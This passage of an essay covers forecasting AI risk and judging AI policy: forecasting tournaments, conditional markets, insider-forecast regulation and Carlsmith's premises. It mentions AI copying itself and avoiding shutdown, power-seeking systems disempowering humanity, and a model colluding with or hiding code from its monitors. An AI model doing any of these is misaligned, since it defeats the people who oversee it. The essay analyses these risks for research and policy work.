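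This difference reflected the groups' disagreements about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

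The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the results pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on such arguments, because there is no historical precedent to cite. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that their failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against them. That inference depends on a link between short-range accuracy and good judgement about the century, which the tournament did not find. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress weaken the inference further.

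Participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried after such a finding, because they wanted demonstrations more than theory. The concerned participants would become less worried if several more years passed without one.

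Even so, the institute expects that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants. This is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more. No single question is likely to close much more on average, because people who expected one answer to bring them together would already disagree less.

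Participants in both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Learning from informed colleagues is sensible, but if everyone does it, a group's confidence may depend on far less independent evidence than you would expect from its size.

### Measuring what an answer would teach

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 and which reasonably likely events would greatly change that estimate. For each event a person chose, the researchers drew a branch showing that person's new estimate if the event happened. The interviews produced 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answers.

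Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it did or did not happen. Estimates of the second kind are called conditional forecasts. Together, the two kinds of estimate give a question's value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's belief on average, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Several formulas can express this, including one based on the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has a 10% chance, so she expects her forecast to score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She also thinks a certain warning event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 30% if the event happened and fall to 5% if it didn't, which is coherent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Once she knows whether it happened, she expects a score of 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08.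 Finding out would therefore remove 0.01 of the original 0.09, or about 11% of her uncertainty. Finding out whether a more shocking event happened would remove about 3%, if that event would raise her estimate to 60% but had only a 1% chance of happening.

McCaslin and colleagues also report results as a share of the uncertainty that an answer would remove. Their best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and the response being ineffective, scored 6.34%. The next best, about AI systems shutting many people in some country out of voting, their own money or other parts of ordinary life, scored 3.55%. Of ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, the best scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

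So interviewing people can find much better questions than choosing popular ones, though even the best question removed about 6% of the uncertainty. The scores also depend on only eight people, who made some estimates in under a minute and were predicting how their own minds would change.

We can learn a lot about the danger from the answer to such a question, but very little about what to do. After a deadly AI accident, people who want an international pause and people who want their own country to stay ahead would both feel vindicated. To find questions that are informative about strategy, researchers could put "Would this action lower the risk?" at the root of the tree. They would then have to forecast what a policy would change, which has its own difficulties.

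### Evidence about AI and evidence about strategy

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

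In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this forecast among the forecasters' failures.

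Someone might have been 50% sure that AI would transform the world within 20 years, and thought that such a proof had a 40% chance of appearing in 2026 if that was true and a 4% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 10:1, so seeing one would move her odds from 1:1 to 10:1 and raise her credence to 91%.

She was also 50% sure that stricter chip controls would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. She thought the proof had a 23% chance of appearing if the controls would help and a 21% chance if they wouldn't. The proof was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the controls would help, so it should raise her confidence in them to about 52%. Whether they help depends largely on how Chinese leaders respond and what American companies do with a longer lead, and a mathematical proof provides almost no evidence about either.

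The ratio would be larger for someone with firmer views about how chip controls and superintelligence interact. If she were sure that controls help only when superintelligence is near, the proof would be good evidence for them, but it would be good evidence against them for alesziegler, who thinks they are most harmful then. Someone who can't tell which view is right should barely change their opinion of the controls.

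If each piece of evidence favoured a hypothesis by 1.1 to 1, she would need about 24 independent pieces to go from 50% to 91% confidence in it. News about AI's abilities is seldom independent. If we treat the four test results from the 2022 tournament as independent, together they favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If all four had the same underlying cause, the ratio should be closer to that for a single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

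Strong evidence about one step of a strategy is also weaker evidence when applied to the whole strategy. Suppose the controls help only if they lengthen the American lead and a longer lead makes AI safer. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other, the chance that both are true is 25%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of the first claim raises its chance to 91%, but raises the chance of both to only 45%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to 1.

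### What experts expect now

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first results, from 339 experts. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in 2026.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, repeating a question from nine months earlier. They answered on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times moved by no more than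 one level.

Superforecasters thus moved about twice as far as experts. On some questions they now expect slightly faster progress than experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, is 2047, against 2050 for experts. The change is consistent with what the sceptics said in the adversarial collaboration, that demonstrations would move them more than theory. But the questions and many of the people are different, and forecasters can expect faster progress without expecting a catastrophe.

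Both groups may still be too cautious. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at just over three hours.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

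The experts were comparing two kinds of world, which may differ in many ways besides speed, and they were not asked how anyone would bring the slower one about. Their forecasts therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by eight percentage points. The experts also expect rapid progress to do more good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 500,000 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The forecasts alone can't establish which world is better, because that also depends on how a person weighs a higher risk of catastrophe against such benefits.

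Another forecast shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the company had already released the models, so the question stayed open. An exact rule makes a forecast easy to score, but this one excluded an event that was very informative about whether governments will act against dangerous models.

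### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting has improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and about 20 points a year earlier. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding forecasters does not help if most of them are weak.

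Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but it admits that the sample is small, and it sells superforecasters' predictions. *The Copier Line* reports that, of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, none demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown, and 442 did worse. On questions where that price is shown, an AI system could therefore come close to a superforecaster largely by staying near it.

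These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Many near-term steps in a strategy raise questions of this kind. An analyst can now quickly get an AI system's estimate of the chance that Congress will pass the Match Act, and expect it to be not much worse than a professional forecaster's.

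She should be more careful with questions about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI systems that make forecasts have underestimated AI progress, just as the best human forecasters have. They may have been unlucky on a set of closely related questions, or their usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, may work badly for a technology that is changing this fast. Telling a system to assume rapid progress does not fix this. Researchers at the institute said that the system then gives higher estimates on every AI question without really working out the implications. AI systems also did much worse on conditional forecasts when the institute tested them about a year ago, which limits their use for predicting the effects of a policy.

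### Questions that never resolve

Forecasters' scores on short-term questions are a weaker guide to their accuracy the further ahead they forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but forecasting events in 2100 means looking about 27,000 days ahead.

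Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI would hardly settle the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration either, even though it is the most direct test. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 99.88% chance and the median concerned participant 80%, so it would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 to 1. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then give the sceptic a 56% chance of being right.

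Claims about what an action changed never resolve, so forecasters can't be scored on whether they were right. Contests can instead reward people for predicting what others think about such a claim, but a community can be very good at that and still be wrong about the claim itself.

Forecasters can at least follow Ngo's rule of naming in advance what would change their minds. The participants in the adversarial collaboration and the eight forecasters in the conditional trees study named events that could happen by 2030, so in a few years others can check whether their views change as they said they would.

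## Forecasting what a policy would change

The simplest way to forecast what a policy would change is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one of the chance of some outcome if the government adopts the policy and one of the chance if it doesn't. The difference between them looks like the policy's effect.

### Scoring when only one branch happens

If Congress passes a bill, the organisers of a forecasting contest can score the "if it passes" forecasts but have to void the "if it fails" forecasts. A betting market likewise refunds the "if it fails" bets. Over many policies, a forecaster's scored forecasts show whether her conditional forecasts are calibrated. They can't show whether the difference between her two forecasts for any one policy was right, and that difference is what a policymaker wants to know.

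Voiding also creates a bad incentive when the forecasts influence the decision. Suppose a minister will fund whichever project her adviser rates more likely to succeed, and will reward him for a low Brier score. He believes a training scheme has a 60% chance of success and an advertising campaign 10%. If he reports these chances honestly, she funds the training scheme and his expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he instead gives the training scheme a 5% chance, she funds the advertising campaign and voids his false forecast, and his expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. He gets a better score by steering her towards the campaign, which will probably fail, because its outcome is easier to predict. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), no scoring rule reliably prevents this kind of manipulation if the decision-maker always takes the top-rated option.

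### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of AI policies. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six people answered a typical question. Metaculus published the median answers and warned that they had "low to moderate resilience".

Participants expected limits on computing power to raise the chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, partly because the top companies could no longer pull ahead by using more chips. The number of developers is an intermediate outcome. More developers could intensify the race, but they could also make power less concentrated. The group that studied the question thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any extra racing, but counting developers in 2030 won't show whether they were right.

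Some of the workshop's estimates are also hard to reconcile, even though the questions defined the forefront of AI development at different times. One estimate was a better than even chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. On another question, the median estimate of how many developers would be at the forefront of transformative AI was four, and the upper quartile was seven.

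Participants also considered language-model agents that improve the software built around them. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% if companies could let models call themselves freely through their programming interfaces, and at 67% if the government restricted this. They gave such restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. If we take these estimates at face value, a campaign that raised the chance of restrictions by ten percentage points would cut the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points.

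Workshop participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They expected governments to act mainly after AI had proved dangerous, so AI would be more likely to have proved dangerous in worlds with a policy than in worlds without one. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the policy's effect.

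### A treaty that helps but looks harmful

Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that an international treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case. Governments are much more likely to sign it if AI is dangerous.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe without the treaty | 30% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 15% | 1% |
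| Chance that governments sign | 60% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 are dangerous and 500 are safe. Governments sign in 300 of the dangerous ones and 50 of the safe ones. Those 350 worlds suffer 300 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.01 = 45.5 catastrophes on average, a rate of 13.0%. The other 650 suffer 200 × 0.30 + 450 × 0.02 = 69, a rate of 10.6%.

Imposing the treaty in every world would cut the risk from 16% to 8%. But a forecaster who understood all this would correctly answer 13.0% if governments sign and 10.6% if they don't, because governments are more likely to sign in more dangerous worlds. Subtracting one answer from the other would wrongly suggest that the treaty adds 2.4 points of risk.

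*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, distinguishes P(A|B), the probability of *A* if you observe *B*, from P(A|do(B)), the probability of *A* if you bring *B* about. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

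The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a treaty has no effect on the risk, which is 5% where governments are careful and 20% where they are careless. If the two are equally likely, and 60% of careful governments sign but 10% of careless ones do, the risk is 7% with the treaty and 15% without it, so the treaty appears to halve the risk. We can't correct for the bias without knowing why governments would sign.

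### Can betting markets choose policies?

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea of using conditional markets to guide decisions to his 1999 article. He later called its use in government futarchy. Voters would decide what they want, such as higher national income, and traders would bet on how much of it each policy would bring. The government would adopt the policy with the best price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that such prices are not causal estimates, and Dynomight has made the same objection since 2022.

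The problem can remain even if the government promises to follow the market. Dynomight gives a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but coin B is the better bet if traders may discover which way it lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and bets on it will be refunded.

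Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market with a rule that he would reveal coin B's nature a day before it closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid coin B up to 90%. The newsletter still defends futarchy, comparing the example to gerrymandering, which distorts elections without discrediting them. It adds that the trick works only if information arrives at just the wrong moment.

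Hanson largely agrees with that diagnosis. He accepts that prices are misleading when new information arrives after traders set them but before the decision. To avoid this, he recommends in *Decision Selection Bias* announcing when the decision will happen and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the right moment to decide will come, the government can hold a new market at each step and include waiting as an option.

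This would work for the treaty. If forecasters knew as much about the danger as governments did, they would forecast 15% with the treaty and 30% without it in a dangerous world, and 1% and 2% in a safe one. Both comparisons would be right. But governments often rely on intelligence that officials may not share or bet on, and companies keep the results of their most important experiments secret. Hanson's conditions are therefore easier to meet for a company choosing a chief executive than for governments negotiating over AI.

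Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026) proposes a second layer of markets, in which traders bet today on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In the treaty example, if the danger will be public by then, the expected prices are 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1% = 8% with the treaty and 16% without it, which gives the treaty's true effect. If the danger will still be secret, the expected prices stay at 13.0% with the treaty and 10.6% without it. The method therefore removes only the part of the bias that comes from information that is secret now but will be public before the decision.

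Even an unbiased market may be inaccurate if traders can't profit enough from correcting its prices. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, pays out in four years and has a 50% chance of being refunded without interest. A savings account paying 4% a year would return about 17% over those four years. To expect a better return from the contract, a trader must think it is worth more than about 67 cents if it isn't refunded, so the price could stay much too low for years.

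### Four remedies and what they cost

A researcher can ask directly, "What would the risk be if governments signed this treaty whatever the danger turned out to be?" In the example, the right answers are 8% and 16%. Policymakers need this question answered, and asking it takes no extra effort, but nobody can score the answers. Some questions instead reward people for predicting what a panel will say, but these are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel, because of an error involving such a question.

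Another remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for dangerous and safe worlds, then combine them according to how likely each world is. This requires a way to tell the worlds apart. Suppose the best available test flags 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones, while governments know which kind of world they are in and act on it. Among flagged worlds, the risk is 14.4% with the treaty and 19.9% without it, so the treaty appears to help. Among the rest, the risk is 9.4% with the treaty and 4.8% without it, so the treaty appears to do harm. Averaging the two gives an apparent benefit of about 0.4 percentage points, when the real benefit is eight. A fairly good test can therefore stop the treaty from looking harmful overall but still hide almost all of its benefit.

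The background facts also have to be ones the policy cannot change. If a treaty works by slowing AI progress, comparing risks with and without it at the same speed of progress leaves out the treaty's intended effect.

A decision-maker can instead choose at random in a small share of cases. The minister might follow her adviser's forecast 95% of the time and fund the other project 5% of the time. She then divides each score by the probability she had given the project she funded, so a score on the less favoured project is multiplied by 20. Each forecast then counts equally on average, and the adviser has no reason to lie. However, she must sometimes fund the project she expects to do worse. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point out that the less often she does this, the more the adviser's rewards vary. If she did it once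 in a thousand cases, the score in that case would be multiplied by 1,000.

Hanson suggests a milder version, which is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be approved. One of his readers asked whether forecasts would then have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and the treaty example shows that they would. If forecasters group random rejections with ordinary ones, their estimate of the risk without a treaty rises only from 10.6% to 11.0%. If they consider only random rejections, they estimate the risk at 26%, compared with 13% when governments sign. This is the correct result, because signing halves the risk in worlds where governments want a treaty.

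A funder could easily use a lottery to choose among similar applications near its cut-off, and a regulator with too few inspectors could use one to choose which companies to inspect. By comparing those chosen with the rest, they would learn the effects of small interventions that they can repeat. No government would decide on a treaty by lottery.

The last remedy is to forecast something that can be observed sooner. Forecasters could predict sales of chipmaking equipment a year after an export law, or successful cyberattacks after a new safety rule. Quicker results allow more forecasts to be scored, but they don't remove the bias, since governments may pass the rule because they expect more attacks. An earlier outcome is also useful only if it tracks the final one.

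Wang and Pfeiffer use a different kind of proxy. Their decision-maker has private evidence about an option, and forecasters try to predict that evidence. She can score their predictions whichever option she chooses, so she can always choose the best one. In their simulations, the evidence is favourable two-thirds of the time if the option would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. A forecaster who thinks success has probability *p* should therefore predict favourable evidence with probability (1 + *p*)/3, which is about 57% when *p* is 70%. The simulated forecasters learned to do about as well as an ideal reasoner with access to all their information.

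For an AI policy, the private evidence might be an independent review that a minister keeps sealed until all the forecasts have been submitted. The method assumes that the reviewers and the forecasters make independent errors. If both groups have read the same flawed studies, forecasters will earn good scores by predicting the reviewers' mistakes.

### Policy forecasts since 2025

The large surveys of the past two years mostly ask what AI will do or whether governments will act, and less often what government action would change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict the release of a new AI system by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The median expert also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

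Some of those forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to prompt protective rules. Their estimates therefore assume some regulation. A politician who took them as the risk without regulation, and decided that no rules were needed, would remove one reason the estimates were low.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) addresses policy more directly. Its survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The experts disagreed about economic effects mainly because they expected different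 results from highly capable AI, not because they expected it at different times. We cannot infer from their support for retraining how much they think it would raise wages or employment.

The Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional forecasts of policies among its main lines of work and gives nuclear risk as its example. For AI, the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* considers safeguards as well as the risks.

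AI systems make it possible to ask many more such questions. *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (2026) describes how a forecaster at the company FutureSearch used AI to make 33 linked forecasts in two days about the June order that had led Anthropic to take down its model Claude Fable. The forecasts covered four possible motives for the order and what each side would do under each motive. The median date for Fable's return to American users was 12 July, later revised to 7 July. Betting markets mostly gave better than even odds of a return by 1 July. Lawfare later reported that the government had restored the model on 1 July, so the markets were closer, though a single date is weak evidence about either method.

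That result does not test the conditional forecasts, which AI systems are known to be weak at making. The author advises using conditional forecasts only for conditions that already hold, such as the government's real motive, or for decisions that the person asking can make now. By that rule, a senator could ask what would follow from her own vote, but a researcher should be wary of asking about the effects of a treaty in 2030.

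### Forecasts as a regulatory alarm

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts before a model has shown dangerous abilities. A public agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause and a human audit. Work could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

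Abaluck's sample question shows how specific the forecasts would have to be. If OpenAI deployed a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards, would an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people by June 2029? The incident would count only if access to the model was a substantial cause of the deaths.

In June, Abaluck judged the best models about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. By autumn, the models had nearly caught up with professionals on short-range questions, which strengthens his case. He also wants regulators to check first whether inside access lets the systems beat public forecasts of more frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security failures. Success on these would be encouraging but would not prove that the systems can forecast disasters.

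The alarm's errors would also be hard to detect. If a forecast of disaster triggers a pause, nobody learns whether the disaster would have happened, so the system could keep overestimating the danger without penalty. If it underestimated the danger, people might find out only through a catastrophe.

The problem with the treaty can occur here in reverse. Suppose half of new models carry a 10% risk of disaster and half carry 0.1%, and auditors stop nine out of ten of the dangerous ones. The average risk from a model that reaches the public is then about 1%, compared with about 5% if every model were released unchecked. A forecasting system asked about the risk "if the company deploys this model" could correctly answer 1%, because deployment would normally mean the model had passed the audit. If regulators skipped the audit because of that answer, it would no longer be correct. Inside access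 reduces this problem, because if the system can already tell which models are dangerous, the auditors' approval adds little information. The question should still specify deployment without any further checks.

To protect secrets, Abaluck would run the forecasting systems in sealed environments that release only probabilities, plus explanations for regulators. To guard against collusion, he would use models of different origins and hide their identities from the companies, in case an advanced model tried to bargain with the systems watching it. He concedes that nobody can entirely stop a model from hiding code from these systems.

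He also does not specify how high the risk must be. He thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action, but even a much smaller chance could justify a shutdown.

More importantly for strategy, he acknowledges that these forecasts "do not reveal the right action". Suppose the alarm goes off because the risk over the next year has reached 6%. A pause might lower it to 2%, or only to 5% if a foreign rival is about to release a similar model. Stronger safeguards might lower the risk further and cost less. To choose, regulators would need a forecast for each response, but they could check only the forecast for the response they chose. They could begin with common harms such as fraud, requiring safeguards in randomly chosen products and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

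## Explicit models of a strategy and the errors of picking the best one

After forecasting the separate parts of a strategy, an analyst still has to combine the forecasts. Most people do this in their heads, where an assumption can change halfway through without anyone noticing. In an explicit model, the analyst writes down each assumption, gives it a number and calculates the result. A critic can then change one number and see how much the result changes.

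### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind in AI safety, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. It splits the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports superforecasters' estimates for the same premises.

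| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
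| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had reassessed.

The breakdown shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. Their higher probabilities for the first three premises would together double his total, but their lower probabilities for the last three would divide it by about 50, with premise 5 alone accounting for a factor of eight. Carlsmith adds that premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, so part of the gap is a disagreement about ethics rather than forecasts.

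Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low. Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Here too the largest difference was in the last premise, about whether power-seeking systems would disempower humanity. Better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive would therefore do little to reduce these disagreements. Even certainty about premise 1 would raise Carlsmith's original total only from 5% to 8%.

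### Does the choice of steps decide the answer?

Soares also warned of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split an argument into many steps and give each one too low a probability. Carlsmith had already discussed this danger and noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false.

He said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. On the number of steps, he replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also restated his argument with three premises, and then as a list of reasons why things might turn out well. Each version still implied a risk of about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

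Multiplying the superforecasters' median for each premise gives 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the whole argument. Medians can produce such a gap even when nobody has made a mistake, so these answers may not show bias, although they look like better evidence of it. For example, three forecasters might judge a two-step argument. The first gives the steps 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their probabilities for the whole argument are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

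The number of steps can't explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares either, because both used the same three steps. The input values matter far more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

### A model of a danger is not a model of a remedy

Carlsmith said he was not asking which interventions would reduce the risk, but readers may still want to use his model for that by guessing which premise a policy would weaken and recalculating.

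Suppose a law requires safety tests that prevent a fifth of the disasters in premise 4, lowering its probability from 65% to 52%. If nothing else changed, the total would fall from 5.1% to 4.1%. But the tests might catch only clumsy systems, which people would have brought under control anyway. The remaining disasters would involve the systems hardest to control, and the probability of premise 5 would rise from 40% to 50%. Since 0.65 × 0.40 and 0.52 × 0.50 are both 0.26, the law would not have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

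To model a remedy, an analyst has to estimate every premise twice, once with the remedy and once without it. She also has to include harms outside the original argument, such as a war over a treaty.

### A table that ranks strategies

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare remedies directly. They consider three:

- Cooperative development: governments use regulation and international agreements to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers build defences against dangerous AI.
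- Strategic advantage: the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, at least in practice, and races to build aligned AI first.
- Global moratorium: countries jointly stop or slow the development of AI above a certain level of ability, to buy time for safety work.

They rank the strategies by how hard AI is to align and how soon transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that could do any economically or scientifically relevant task a person can do remotely. In simplified form, their preferences are:

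| | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to align | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Mostly cooperative development, with stronger oversight | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

The difficulty of alignment doesn't change the ranking of strategies if transformative AI is more than 20 years away, but it reverses the ranking if AI is less than five years away. Racing is best if alignment is easy, but if alignment is very hard, Martin and colleagues call a race suicidal because nobody could control what the winner built. Timing can also reverse the ranking. Even if alignment is easy, they lean towards a moratorium if AI is about to arrive (their example was 2027, then about three years away), because society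 would have no time to prepare for its misuse.

Martin and colleagues reached these preferences by judgement rather than calculation. They assume that the reader starts out indifferent between the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic, and that all three are feasible in principle. Separately, they judge that cooperative development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest.

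They also consider how easily governments could switch strategies. Cooperative development can turn into a race or a moratorium. A race is hard to call off because it destroys the trust that an agreement would need. A moratorium could give way to cooperation, but if chips had kept improving during it, AI might advance very suddenly once it ended. So they would make cooperative development the default wherever it can work, but they doubt that it can work on very short timelines.

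### Finding where the ranking reverses

Each cell of the table assumes we know how hard alignment is and when AI will arrive. We have to choose a strategy without knowing either, and the strategy that suits the most likely cell may not be the best choice overall.

Take someone who expects transformative AI within five years and has to decide whether to support a race or campaign for a moratorium. She uses these invented figures for the risk of catastrophe:

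| | Alignment is manageable | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 80% |
| Campaign for a moratorium and succeed | 5% | 30% |
| Campaign for a moratorium and fail | 15% | 85% |

A failed campaign is worse than racing because she assumes the most careful developers would have slowed down while others continued. She gives a 30% chance that alignment is very hard and a 20% chance that the campaign succeeds. The risk is then 31.0% if she supports the race and 31.3% if she campaigns for the moratorium.

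A sensitivity analysis shows how much this result depends on each input. She varies one input across its plausible range, keeps the others fixed, and looks for the value at which the ranking reverses:

| Input | Range | Result at the low end | Result at the high end | Ranking reverses at |
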